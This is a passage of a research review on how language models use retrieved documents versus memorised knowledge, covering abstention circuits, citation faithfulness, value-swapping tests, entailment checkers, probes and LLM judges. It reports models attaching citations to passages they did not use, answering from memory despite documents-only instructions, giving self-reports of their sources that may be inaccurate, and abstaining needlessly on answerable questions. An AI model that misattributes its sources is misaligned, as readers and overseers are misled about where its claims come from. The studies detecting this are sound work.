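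The researchers found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B. All of these results come from intervention experiments. The researchers also report that versions of Llama in which the value differed more between the two instructions did better at the task (a correlation of 0.908, where 1 is perfect).

This finding is compatible with heads changing roles, since many heads can contribute to one direction and the contributing heads can vary. Its main limitation is that the task always offered two answers. The direction worked best when the model could copy the context's answer directly, so it may not help when the passage lacks the answer.

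### Recognising a name

Whether a model abstains may depend partly on whether it recognises the subject. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) describes directions in a model's internal activations that indicate whether it can recall facts about a person, film or other subject. By changing the strength of these directions, researchers could make a model refuse questions about subjects it could recall facts about, or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. They found the directions in a base model, which is trained only to continue text. The same directions affected refusals in the chat model built from it, so chat training seems to have reused them.

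Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older commercial model. The model has a group of internal features, active by default, that lead it to say it has too little information. When the question is about someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known subjects suppress this default, and the model answers. When asked about an unknown name, Michael Batkin, it declines. When researchers artificially activated the features for known answers, the model said that Batkin plays chess.

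The mechanism can also fail without any intervention. If Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person, the features for known subjects may still suppress the refusal, and the model makes up an answer.

Suppression of the default refusal could explain some parametric leakage. The Eiffel Tower is very well known, so a question about it should suppress the refusal even if the passage doesn't give the date asked for. But this is only a hypothesis, because Anthropic's examples had no documents. Anthropic also warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and takes hours of human work for a few dozen words, while RAG prompts often contain thousands.

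### The margin between answering and abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the choice between answering and abstaining most directly. They measured it just before the model writes its first token. They listed 17 tokens that usually begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Cannot" and "I" (as in "I don't know"), and treated every other token as the beginning of an answer. They then defined a margin:

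Δ = (top answering logit) − (top abstaining logit)

The model prefers to answer if Δ is zero or more and to abstain if Δ is negative. Although Δ is based only on the first token, its sign matched the full response 97.6% of the time. Most of the exceptions began as answers and became abstentions partway through.

The researchers tested ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion weights from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They took 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, and half of the questions were unanswerable. The table gives averages over the ten models, with results judged by the sign of Δ.

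| Benchmark | Why some questions have no answer | Unanswerable questions answered (%) | Answerable questions declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | Nobody knows the answer, and there is no document | 32.8 | 24.3 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The passage does not support an answer | 38.7 | 22.1 |
| MuSiQue | One of the documents needed is missing | 10.2 | 41.9 |

On average, the models preferred to answer 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 9B to 41% for Gemma 4B. They also declined 29% of the answerable ones, so they erred in both directions. On MuSiQue, where each question requires several facts, they were much too cautious.

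Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions, even when it stayed above zero. The researchers measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher Δ than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. A score of 0.5 would be no better than chance. The scores ranged from 0.640 to 0.913 and averaged 0.811. The models therefore had information about which questions were unanswerable, but it often wasn't enough to make them abstain.

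This doesn't prove that the information was present for every question the models wrongly answered, since AUROC measures performance across the whole set. Other evidence suggests that models often have more of this information than their answers show. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) could tell from the middle layers of 16 models whether documents were sufficient, insufficient or contradictory, but most of those models did little better than chance when prompted to act on the difference.

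### Which components push towards an answer

Because the residual stream is a sum, Nguyen and colleagues could split Δ into contributions from individual components:

Δ = κ + v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ

Each v is the contribution of one attention head or feed-forward layer, and κ covers the few remaining terms. A positive contribution favours answering and a negative one favours abstaining.

Added up layer by layer, the contributions consistently rose in favour of answering until about 80% of the way through the layers, even when the model went on to abstain correctly. In those cases, the total then fell sharply. When the model wrongly answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through, then fell too late to change the outcome.

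To find the components responsible, the researchers multiplied each candidate's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. They adjusted the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they applied pressure to open all the gates in one run and to close them all in another. They call the components whose gates resisted the pressure the commit-abstain circuit. It made up between 2.0% and 11.8% of the components, depending on the model.

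They call a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open. In every model, commitment-promoting components were more common in the earlier layers. From this they conclude that early components build up a commitment to answer, and that later ones act against it but are often too weak to correct it.

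However, the rule can label a component commitment-promoting even if it helps the model abstain. For example, a component that contributes nothing on answerable questions and −2 on unanswerable ones would help the model abstain when it should, so its gate would stay open and it would get that label. The results of switching components off suggest that this may have happened. Removing the commitment-promoting group turned 31.7% of all responses from abstentions into answers, and only 3.4% from answers into abstentions. If these components mainly pushed the model to answer, removing them should have made it abstain more. The researchers' explanation is that the group helps the model distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Removing it did lower the average AUROC by 0.17, compared with 0.069 for random components.

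Removing the abstention-promoting group changed 17.1% of responses from abstentions to answers and 7.8% from answers to abstentions, as expected from the group's label. But in four of the ten models, more responses changed to abstentions than to answers.

Amplifying the components had effects that better matched their labels. When the researchers multiplied the output of abstention-promoting components by 3, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7%. Multiplying it by 1,000 had almost no effect in most models, but multiplying the output of commitment-promoting components by 1,000 nearly eliminated needless abstentions. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the abstention signals are weaker. However, a factor of 1,000 overwhelms everything else in the stream, so the results at that scale are weak evidence about normal use.

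The interventions are therefore strong evidence that a small group of components affects whether these models answer. The account of early commitment and weak late correction is plausible, but it is based more on the layer-by-layer totals, which are correlational, than on the labels.

Two worked cases show how much the causes of a wrong decision can differ. In the first, the researchers asked Llama 3B whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of multiple sclerosis. The model answered yes, although the benchmark treats this as an open research question. Δ was +7.94, and a single feed-forward layer contributed +8.27, so Δ would have been slightly negative without that layer.

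In the second, Ministral 3B received a passage stating that many of the Labour Party's key figures had not returned to the Scottish Parliament. The question, "Many of whose key figures returned to parliament?", assumed the opposite. The circuit's contributions added up to −5.22, which clearly favoured abstaining, but the rest of the model outweighed them, giving a Δ of +1.37. The model replied that Labour's key figures did not return. The study counts this as a failure to abstain, but many users would find the reply acceptable because it corrects the question and agrees with the passage.

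### Why a small change of wording can reverse an answer

The margin also helps explain why a change in wording reverses some answers but not others. The following table illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a developer adds a sentence to the prompt about missing answers, and this lowers every answering logit by 0.5 and raises every abstaining logit by 0.5, so Δ falls by 1 on every question.

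| Question and wording | Top answering logit | Top abstaining logit | Δ | Chance of answering (%) | More likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close call, old wording | 14.4 | 14.0 | +0.4 | 60 | Answer |
| Close call, new wording | 13.9 | 14.5 | −0.6 | 35 | Abstention |
| Strong preference, old wording | 18.0 | 12.0 | +6.0 | 99.8 | Answer |
| Strong preference, new wording | 17.5 | 12.5 | +5.0 | 99.3 | Answer |

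Counting only the two top tokens, the chance of answering is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−Δ). If the model always writes the more likely token, the new sentence reverses its response to the first question and does not change its response to the second. If the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, it may or may not answer the first question under either wording.

The user can't tell how close the decision was, because once the first token determines which answer the model gives, the rest of the sentence usually follows fluently. An answer with a margin of 0.4 can read as confidently as one with a margin of 6. A developer who tested the new wording only on questions with large margins would conclude that it had no effect.

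Actual changes of wording affect some questions more than others, and some changes have much larger effects. In the label experiment by Zhu and colleagues, changing "Reference:" to "Example:" moved a similar gap, between a false option and the correct one, by about 15 on average.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that both training and testing encourage models to guess. They compare a model to a student taking a difficult exam. If a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, any guess that might be right scores better on average than not answering. A guess with a 20% chance of being right, for example, earns 0.2 points on average.

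If a wrong answer instead loses one point, the same guess earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, so abstaining is better. With that penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues want the developers of the most influential benchmarks to change their scoring, because adding a few separate hallucination tests would leave the main incentive to guess in place.

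They also argue that some errors would arise even without this incentive. A model first learns by imitating text. If that text gives it no way to tell a true statement from a similar false one, such as the right date of an obscure event from a plausible wrong date, it will sometimes produce the false one.

The argument fits fabrication better than it fits some kinds of parametric leakage. A model that adds 1889 to an answer about the Eiffel Tower isn't guessing, because it has learned the date well. A penalty for wrong answers wouldn't discourage this, since the date is right. To discourage leakage, scoring has to penalize answers that the documents don't support, even true ones. The tests that Joren and colleagues used rewarded unsupported answers if they were true.

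Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and statistics, so their work doesn't show how much of any particular model's behaviour comes from scoring. Claude's default refusal suggests that training can also discourage guessing. Anthropic describes Claude's training against hallucination as relatively successful, though imperfect.

### Training with and without documents

After its initial training on a large body of text, a model usually goes through instruction tuning, in which it learns from examples of requests and good responses. Some of these examples include a document to work from and others don't. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of including documents. They trained two versions each of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, one with documents in the examples and one without. Because they varied the training themselves,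 their results are stronger evidence about causes than a comparison of finished commercial models would be.

When the researchers supplied relevant documents with the questions, the versions trained with documents were 5.5 percentage points more accurate on average across 11 question sets. The gain was larger on a set whose documents contradict what models usually know, where accuracy rose from 54.1% to 75.1% for Llama 2, from 60.7% to 72.3% for Llama 3.1 and from 58.2% to 71.0% for Qwen 2.5. But Qwen's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 60.0% to 54.2%.

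The researchers also recorded which part of the text received the most attention as each version wrote a token. In the version trained without documents, the document received the most attention for 23.6% of tokens, and the model's own earlier words did for 51.1%. In the version trained with documents, the figures were 60.6% and 31.7%. That version's greater attention to the document fits its better accuracy, but this is a correlation, since the researchers never altered the attention directly to see whether accuracy changed.

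The versions trained with documents did worse when they had to answer from memory. To find out why, the researchers trained further versions on false facts that contradicted facts the models had already learned. Versions that saw the false facts without documents memorised them more strongly, and forgot more of the original facts, than versions that saw them alongside supporting documents. It seems that when a document already supplies the answer, a model can learn to give it without storing it as strongly in its weights.

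This agrees with the much older result from Longpre and colleagues, whose T5 models relied more on memory when their training passages often lacked the answer. In both cases, the models learned to use whichever source had been useful during training.

A company that wants one model for every purpose therefore has to compromise. Lee and colleagues found that a single model was best balanced when about half of its training examples included documents. Keeping two models and choosing between them based on whether the user supplies a document worked even better.

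The tests supplied relevant documents, so they don't show whether this training helps a model abstain when the documents lack the answer. It could even make the model less likely to abstain, if the model learns from its examples that the document always contains something to use. Avoiding that would presumably require training examples in which the document lacks the answer and the correct response is to say so.

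Developers who use a finished model can't easily tell what mixture of data it learned from, and the effects of later training vary widely. Fouilhé and colleagues compared base models with versions that companies had trained further. When a false statement contradicted the model's memory, further training lowered the share of remembered answers by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 but raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. It lowered the share by 5.0 points in the Reasoning versions, which were built from the same Ministral base models.

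## Tests of whether leaked knowledge can be detected

Grounding instructions don't stop all parametric leakage, so developers need a way to detect it in answers. Software can catch many additions by checking whether the documents support the answer. It is much harder to tell whether the answer came from the documents, because a model can write the same sentence from memory.

### Checking each claim against the passages

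The usual check splits the answer into claims and gives each one, along with a supplied passage, to an entailment model, which is a language model trained to judge whether one text shows another to be true. If the passage names the Eiffel Tower's designer but gives no date, a good checker accepts a claim about the designer and rejects one about the year.

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, built a widely used version of this check into a benchmark called ALCE. The model under test has to cite its passages, and each sentence counts as one claim. A sentence gets a score of 1 or 0:

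citation recall = 1 if φ(cited passages, sentence) = 1, and 0 otherwise

Here φ is the entailment model's output for the cited passages joined together. A sentence without a citation scores 0. A separate precision score penalises a citation if its passage can't support the sentence alone and the other cited passages support the sentence without it.

The recall score agreed with human annotators 85.1% of the time. It rejected 82.3% of the sentences that annotators considered insufficiently supported, and annotators agreed with 84.2% of its rejections. The precision score was less reliable, with 77.6% agreement, partly because the entailment model can't recognise partial support.

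A sentence can contain a date the model supplied from memory even if the rest is supported, so *ALiiCE* (2024) splits sentences into smaller claims. In one of its examples, the sentence-level check marked a citation as redundant, although the passage was a reasonable source for one of the sentence's two claims. Joining several passages can also produce a text too long for the entailment model to process.

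In one trial by Gao and colleagues, ChatGPT answered questions without any documents, so every fact came from its memory. Software then searched for the passage that best matched each sentence and attached it as a citation. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, these answers had an average citation recall of 26.7%, compared with 73.6% when ChatGPT had read five passages first. The check therefore rejected most of the sentences written from memory, but about a quarter passed even though ChatGPT had never seen the cited passages.

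A better entailment model would not fix this, because it would still test support and not provenance.

### Citations chosen to fit the answer

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the model to write it. A post-rationalised citation can be correct but is never faithful, because the document did not help cause the statement.

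They illustrate this with a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany. One supplied document states this, and another only praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model answers from memory and then cites the first document, a reader can't distinguish the result from a faithful citation. If it cites the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" appears there, a reader can discover the mistake.

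Their experiment looked for mistakes of that visible kind. They used Command R+, a model from the company Cohere with 104 billion weights and special training for RAG. It answered questions from Natural Questions and attached citations. The researchers then took short phrases that it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and appended them to other documents without any surrounding fact. When they asked again, they counted how often the model cited the altered document for the same phrase:

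- 12% of the time when the altered document was a random one.
- 57% when the model had judged the document relevant but had not cited it before.
- 55% when the model had already cited the document for something else.

A bare phrase at the end of a document doesn't support anything, so the model was often choosing citations by matching words. Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalised, which goes further than the experiment allows. The document that did support the phrase could still be in the prompt, and the model may have read the fact there and then cited carelessly. The experiment is good evidence of careless citation, but it can't show how many answers came from memory.

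### Changing a value and asking again

Wallat and colleagues also suggest that if a citation is faithful, altering the relevant information in the document should change the answer or how the model reaches it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used this idea to measure where answers come from, adapting the substitution method of Longpre and colleagues. Their test has four steps:

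1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. Software looks for a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages. It skips any number that also appears in the question.
3. It replaces that number everywhere in the passages, including their titles, with a false one. By default, a false year is 18 to 40 years away from the true one.
4. The model answers the question again. If it gives the false number, the test counts the claim as coming from the context. If it gives the original number, the claim counts as coming from memory.

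The prompt was ALCE's default, which required the model to answer "using only the provided search results", so a model that returned the original number was breaking that instruction. It also required the model to "Cite at least one document and at most three documents in each sentence", so the model was not allowed to leave a sentence written from memory uncited.

Abbas and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the results for 800 ASQA questions per model, excluding cases where the test was inconclusive.

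| Model | Claims from memory (%) | Memory claims with a citation (%) | Context claims with a citation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2 | 17 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5 | 44 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3 | 95 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2 | 100 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3 | 89 | 93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7 | 94 | 98 |

The share of claims from memory rose with model size within the Qwen family, though mostly between the smallest and largest models. Model family mattered at least as much as size, since Llama's rate was nearly twice that of the similar-sized Qwen2.5-7B.

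The four models above 1.5 billion weights attached citations to 89 to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as to their other claims. The two smallest models often ignored the citation format. The rule that every sentence needs a citation probably explains much of this. Real products commonly use the same rule, and under it readers can't tell from the presence of a citation whether the model used the document.

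In one case, the edited passages dated the start or end of the Seljuk Empire to 1866. Qwen2.5-7B wrote that the empire began in 1037, the correct year, and cited two of those passages. In another, when asked who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, the model named the actor and added that the film came out in 1977, although the edited passages gave 1952. The year wasn't part of the question, so a test that scores only short answers would miss this leak. When the model did follow the passages, its answers could be absurd, such as that the first iPhone was released on June 29, 1967.

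### What the returned value shows

In the original run, the passages and the model's memory agreed, so the model could have used either. The second run shows which one the model uses when they disagree. Abbas and colleagues treat that one as the source of the original claim too. This is reasonable, but a claim attributed to memory may have come from the passages, or the reverse.

A model might have read the date from the passage the first time, then rejected the false date as implausible, and the results suggest that this happens. When the researchers shifted dates by 2 to 5 years, the share of claims classed as coming from memory was 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B. With a shift of 120 to 200 years, it rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. The researchers consider the smallest shift the closest to a measure of where a claim came from, because it gives a model little reason to suspect the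 false year.

The opposite error is harder to measure. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right value without any documents for 220 of its claims, but it followed the edited passages on 191 of them. It may still have relied on memory for some of those 191 in the original run, when the passages didn't contradict what it remembered. The test counts all 191 as coming from the context, so it could be missing many claims that came from memory.

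In 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false value but also mentioned another as the true one and questioned the source. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, for example, it answered 2029, as the passages stated, but noted that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. Abbas and colleagues had not anticipated such answers and counted them as coming from the context. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

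Three human annotators judged 120 of this model's answers, and their majority verdict matched the automatic labels 82.8% of the time. Most disagreements involved answers that followed the passage while objecting to it. The annotators tended to attribute these answers to memory.

When the prompt included four worked examples of cited answers, 12.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's claims came from memory, compared with 5.4% when it included none. The number of retrieved passages made no significant difference.

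### An error in the passage titles

The first version of the experiment gave rates about twice as high. The software had replaced the value in the body of each passage but not in its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might have 2029 in its text, so a model could read the true year from the title, and the test would record this as an answer from memory.

The researchers found the error because human annotators disagreed with 18 of the 97 labels that could be compared, and the error caused 15 of those disagreements. Depending on the condition, the true value was still visible in a title or in the question for 31 to 95% of the claims originally labelled as coming from memory. The next table shows the effect of the correction, which also removed questions containing the true value.

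| Model and questions | Claims from memory before correction (%) | After correction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ASQA | 12.4 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ASQA | 18.7 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ASQA | 22.3 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ELI5 | 14.7 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QAMPARI | 16.2 | 2.4 |

ELI5 contains questions that need long explanations, and QAMPARI contains questions whose answers are lists. The corrected rates are very rough because they are based on only four claims from memory for ELI5 and three for QAMPARI. The same mistake could inflate the results of any experiment that swaps values in documents, since each overlooked copy of the true answer makes a model appear to rely on the documents less than it does.

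The test also covers only numbers. About 70% of ASQA answers contained a usable number, but only 16.5% of ELI5 answers and 21.8% of QAMPARI answers did. Names, causes and general statements may leak at different rates. In another 19 to 24% of cases, the model gave neither the true nor the false value.

The largest model had 14 billion weights, so the results can't be confidently extended to leading commercial models. Leakage rose with model size within the Qwen family, which suggests that larger models might leak more. However, *Three Regimes* found that recent commercial models almost always followed a false sentence under a documents-only instruction, although its documents were much simpler. Researchers could settle this by running the value-swapping test on commercial models, since it requires only editing the passages and asking again.

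### Why the entailment check missed these claims

Abbas and colleagues then tested whether an entailment check could identify which claims came from memory without a second run. They measured this by AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5. Their main entailment model scored between 0.452 and 0.553 on the six models, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Three other entailment models did not do meaningfully better.

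They attribute this to post-rationalised citation, in which a model answers from memory and then picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the check finds support. That explanation holds for ordinary passages but not for this experiment, because the software had removed the remembered value from every passage. None of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 claims from memory had a cited passage that contained the value. A passage that gives 1866 does not support a claim about 1037, so a competent checker should have rejected the citation.

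The entailment model gave claims from memory an average support score of 0.329, higher than the 0.214 it gave claims from the context. Even when the researchers checked only the cited passage, its AUROC was 0.532, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. These entailment models apparently scored whether a passage was about the right subject, without accounting for the number. The researchers did not try the much larger entailment model that Gao and colleagues used, which might have done better.

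The experiment shows a weakness in particular checkers, which a developer could fix. A true document can also support a claim the model took from memory. This limitation follows from the definition of support, so better checkers would not remove it. A developer who confuses the two problems might give up on entailment checks that would catch wrong dates, or expect a better checker to show where a claim came from.

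### Comparing predictions with and without the passages

A detector can compare the probability the model assigns to a value in its answer with and without the passages. If the probability is already high without them, the model may have taken the value from memory. If it is high only with them, the value probably came from the passages.

One way to measure how sure a model is uses entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

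The sum is over every possible next token, and p is each token's probability. Entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability, and rises as the probability spreads over several.

For example, suppose a model has to fill in the notice period in a contract. Without the contract, it gives four common periods a probability of 0.25 each, so the entropy is 1.39. After reading the contract, it gives one of them 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, and the entropy falls to 0.17. If the model instead has to fill in the year the Eiffel Tower was completed, it might give 1889 a probability of 0.94 without any passage and 0.02 to each of three other years. Reading a passage with the date reduces the entropy only from 0.29 to 0.17. The small drop suggests that the model had already learned the year.

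Abbas and colleagues compared ten detectors on the same claims. The table groups the detectors by what they measure, with scores averaged over the six models.

| What the detector measures | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Change in the prediction at the disputed number when the passages are added | 0.79 |
| Change in the predictions over the whole sentence | 0.67–0.70 |
| Effect of removing or keeping particular passages | 0.59–0.67 |
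| Support from the passages, or preference between answers | 0.46–0.51 |

Looking at the disputed number alone works better than looking at the whole sentence, because most words in the sentence have nothing to do with where the number came from. Removing passages one at a time is a common way to find which ones influenced an answer, but it works less well here because the model may still get the number from another passage or from memory.

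Probabilities measured only with the passages present were useless for detection, scoring close to 0.5 on most models. Once a passage gives the date, the model assigns it a high probability whether or not it learned the date in training. Any detector that examines only the model's final predictions as it writes has the same problem, because the passages are always present.

The leading score of 0.79 also depends on knowing which number to examine. A real detector would have to examine every number in the answer. When the researchers did this for Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.668, and the detector ranked the right number first in only 51.3% of answers.

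More fundamentally, the method detects whether a model learned a fact in training, not whether its answer came from memory. A model that copied 1889 from a passage about the Eiffel Tower would look suspicious because it had also learned the date before. When Qwen2.5-7B could produce a value without documents, 13.2% of its claims came from memory, compared with 2.9% when it couldn't. Leakage was more likely for values it had learned, but the model still followed the passages most of the time. Among claims it could produce without documents, the detector's AUROC was only 0.651.

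### When a warning is worth showing

A product could use such a detector to mark suspicious claims for the reader to check, but this helps only if enough of the warnings are right. Abbas and colleagues use a simple rule to work out how many must be right.

Let c be the cost of missing a claim from memory, divided by the cost of a false warning. The detector's precision is the share of its warnings that are right. A correct warning saves c, and a false one costs 1, so the average benefit of a warning is:

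precision × c − (1 − precision) = precision × (1 + c) − 1

This is positive only if:

precision > 1 ÷ (1 + c)

If the two errors are equally bad, c is 1 and more than half of the warnings have to be right. If a missed claim is three times as bad as a false warning, c is 3 and more than a quarter have to be right.

Qwen2.5-14B had the highest precision of the six models, 0.45, so 45 out of 100 warnings would be right and 55 wrong. If a right warning does as much good as a wrong one does harm, the net benefit is 45 − 55 = −10, and it would be better to show no warnings. If the good is three times the harm (c = 3), the net benefit is 3 × 45 − 55 = +80.

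A detector with a fairly good AUROC can have such low precision because claims from memory are rare. Qwen2.5-7B took 8.2% of its claims from memory, which is 82 in every 1,000. A detector that marked half of those 82 and only 15% of the other 918 would give 41 correct warnings and about 138 false ones, a precision of 23%.

Even at c = 3, warnings reduced the total cost of errors for only three of the six models, by 32.1% for Qwen2.5-14B, 7.4% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 2.9% for Llama. The largest reduction, 46%, required c = 5 and a warning on 35% of Qwen2.5-14B's claims.

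The right value of c depends on the use. Checking a citation takes a minute, while a wrong notice period can bind a customer to another year of a contract, so c could be far above 5 for contract questions. It may then be simpler to check every important figure by hand than to let the detector choose which ones to check.

### Reading the model's internal state

A model's hidden layers may contain information that is missing from its final predictions. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) tested this in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* with a probe, a small classifier that reads those layers. To get examples whose source was certain, they gave three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights only one possible source at a time.

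Researchers first tested whether a model could name a person, place or thing from Wikipedia without help. If it could, they removed the name from the passage so the model had to recall it; otherwise, they left the name in so the model had to read it there. They then trained a probe to distinguish the two cases using the model's internal state.

The best probes scored 0.95 to 0.96 on macro-F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.0. They also reached 92 to 99% accuracy on questions from two other test sets. A classifier given only the text of the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.68, so differences in wording explain only a little of the result.

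These scores are much higher than those in *Cited but Unused*, but the task was easier. Every example had only one source available, so the probe may have learned to detect whether the name was in the prompt. The model also knew every name it recalled and none of the names it read. *Do I Know This Entity?* found that models have internal signals for whether they recognise a name, and a probe could score well by reading those. Neither shortcut would help when a familiar fact is also in the document.

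Some evidence suggests that the probe learned more than this. It worked on a test set whose documents contradicted the model's memory, so both sources were available, and it did better there than a probe built for such conflicts. The probe could be a promising start, but researchers still need to test it on documents that agree with what the model knows, using claims whose source they can establish some other way.

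Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *The Attribution Blind Spot*. Their method detects whether a passage was in the model's training data, but they acknowledge that it doesn't detect whether the model used its memory of the passage. A model can read a passage from the prompt even if it saw the same passage in training.

Yu and colleagues tested a method for predicting whether a passage was in a model's training data. It runs the model with and without the passage and compares the hidden states at the last token. For each selected layer, it reduces the difference to one number, and a classifier uses these numbers to make the prediction. In tests on nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 250 short Wikipedia passages, the method's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. Methods based on the probability the model assigned to the text scored only 0.55 to 0.60.

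Even as a test of training data, this is hard to interpret. The passages supposedly in the training data came from Wikipedia before March 2017, and the others from after February 2018. The models date from 2024, so they had probably seen many of the later passages too. The classifier may have detected differences between older and newer articles rather than whether a model had seen them. When the researchers compared passages on similar subjects, the results hardly changed for two of three models, but the passages still differed in date.

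On another set of Wikipedia passages, from a benchmark called MIMIR, the method scored 0.48 to 0.55, no better than guessing. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the different origins of the two groups of passages in MIMIR. It is not clear why that would make the groups harder to tell apart, since a difference in origin usually helps a classifier.

### Detectors that don't need the documents

A probe can also score well without comparing the answer with the documents. Magata and Shimomura's *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?* (ICML 2026) audited probes that distinguish sound answers from hallucinated ones. These probes read a model's internal state while the model processes an answer that someone else wrote.

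The researchers ran each probe with the question, documents and answer, then without the documents, and then with the answer alone. A probe that checks an answer against the documents should fail without them.

On PHANTOM, a set of questions about long financial documents, a probe given all the inputs scored 0.97 out of 1 for how well it ranked the answers. The answer alone accounted for 80.6% of the probe's advantage over the baseline, though the documents also contributed.

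In a more extreme test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote false answers to match existing true ones, and the probe did almost as well with the answer alone as with the full input. The false answers probably had a recognisable style. The answer alone was much less informative on TruthfulQA, where people wrote both the true and false answers. However, TruthfulQA has no documents, so results on it can't show whether a probe would use them.

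Leaked facts may be worded like any other text, so a probe that has learned what invented answers sound like might catch a fabricated figure in a financial report but miss a correct date that the model recalled from memory. Running the detector again without the documents is an easy way to check whether it depends on wording alone before relying on it.

### Asking the model where its answer came from

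A user could ask the model whether it used the document. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied what determines the reply. They gave four open models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, a one-sentence document and a simple question such as "What is the capital of France?" After each model answered, they asked it whether the answer came from the document or its own knowledge.

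When the document gave Paris as the capital of France, the models said the answer came from the document. When the document was about the capital of Canada, they still answered Paris but credited their own knowledge. The answers and the sources the models reported matched the researchers' expectations in 92 to 100% of runs, except that one model often refused to answer when the document was irrelevant.

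A model might produce such a report by looking back at the document and checking whether it contains the answer. To test this, the researchers edited the model's cache after it had answered but before asking where the answer came from. The cache holds the stored numbers through which later tokens can attend to earlier ones. Removing the document from the cache, or replacing it with an irrelevant one, never changed the report. The models could quote the replacement, so they could read it.

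The researchers then kept the document the same but replaced the stored numbers for the question and answer with those from another run, which had exactly the same question and answer but a different document. Every report changed to match the other run. For example, when a model had answered "Paris" given a supporting document, its report now attributed the answer to its own knowledge.

The reports therefore depend on something the model stored while answering, which is more promising than if it had made them up afterwards. The internal directions that changed the reports could also change which source the model used, though less strongly.

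But this doesn't show that the reports are accurate. When the document says that Paris is the capital, the model also knows it from training, and nobody can say which source it used. The stored numbers may reflect only that a supporting document was available. Afendulev and colleagues point out that their experiments don't distinguish between a document being available and the model using it. They also analysed only runs that began with the expected report, so the perfect rates measure how the report changes, not how often it is right. Until someone tests the reports on claims with a known source, a model's statement that it used the document is weak evidence that it did.

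### Judges that already know the answer

Developers often judge answers with a general language model instead of a specialised entailment model. The general model can also rely on its own knowledge, as GPT-4o did with the toothache remedies in the experiment by Sun and colleagues.

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem with 13 judges. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to decide whether the two answers matched. The researchers then replaced the reference with a false one. For example, they changed the reference answer for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. A judge that relies on the reference should then accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan".

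The next table shows the hardest condition, in which the researchers replaced answers to school science questions with random answers of the same type.

| Judge | Rejected the false answer that matched the reference (%) | Accepted the true answer that contradicted it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.0 | 14.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.9 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5 | 1.2 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69.7 | 57.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 52.9 | 76.9 |
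| Qwen-3-30B | 85.3 | 16.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B, with reasoning | 5.6 | 25.4 |

The right-hand column is more worrying for detecting leakage, because a well-informed judge is most likely to overlook correct additions from memory. A judge that accepts a true answer that contradicts its reference might also accept 1889 when the passages contain no date, because the year matches what the judge learned in training. Lee and colleagues tested short reference answers, not passages, so applying their result to passages is an inference.

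The judges' own knowledge does seem to cause the loss of accuracy. When the researchers chose a new reference that matched what the judge had learned, the loss almost disappeared. Judges also followed the reference more readily on facts that change quickly, which they are less likely to have learned firmly. For most judges, plausible false references caused much smaller losses than random ones.

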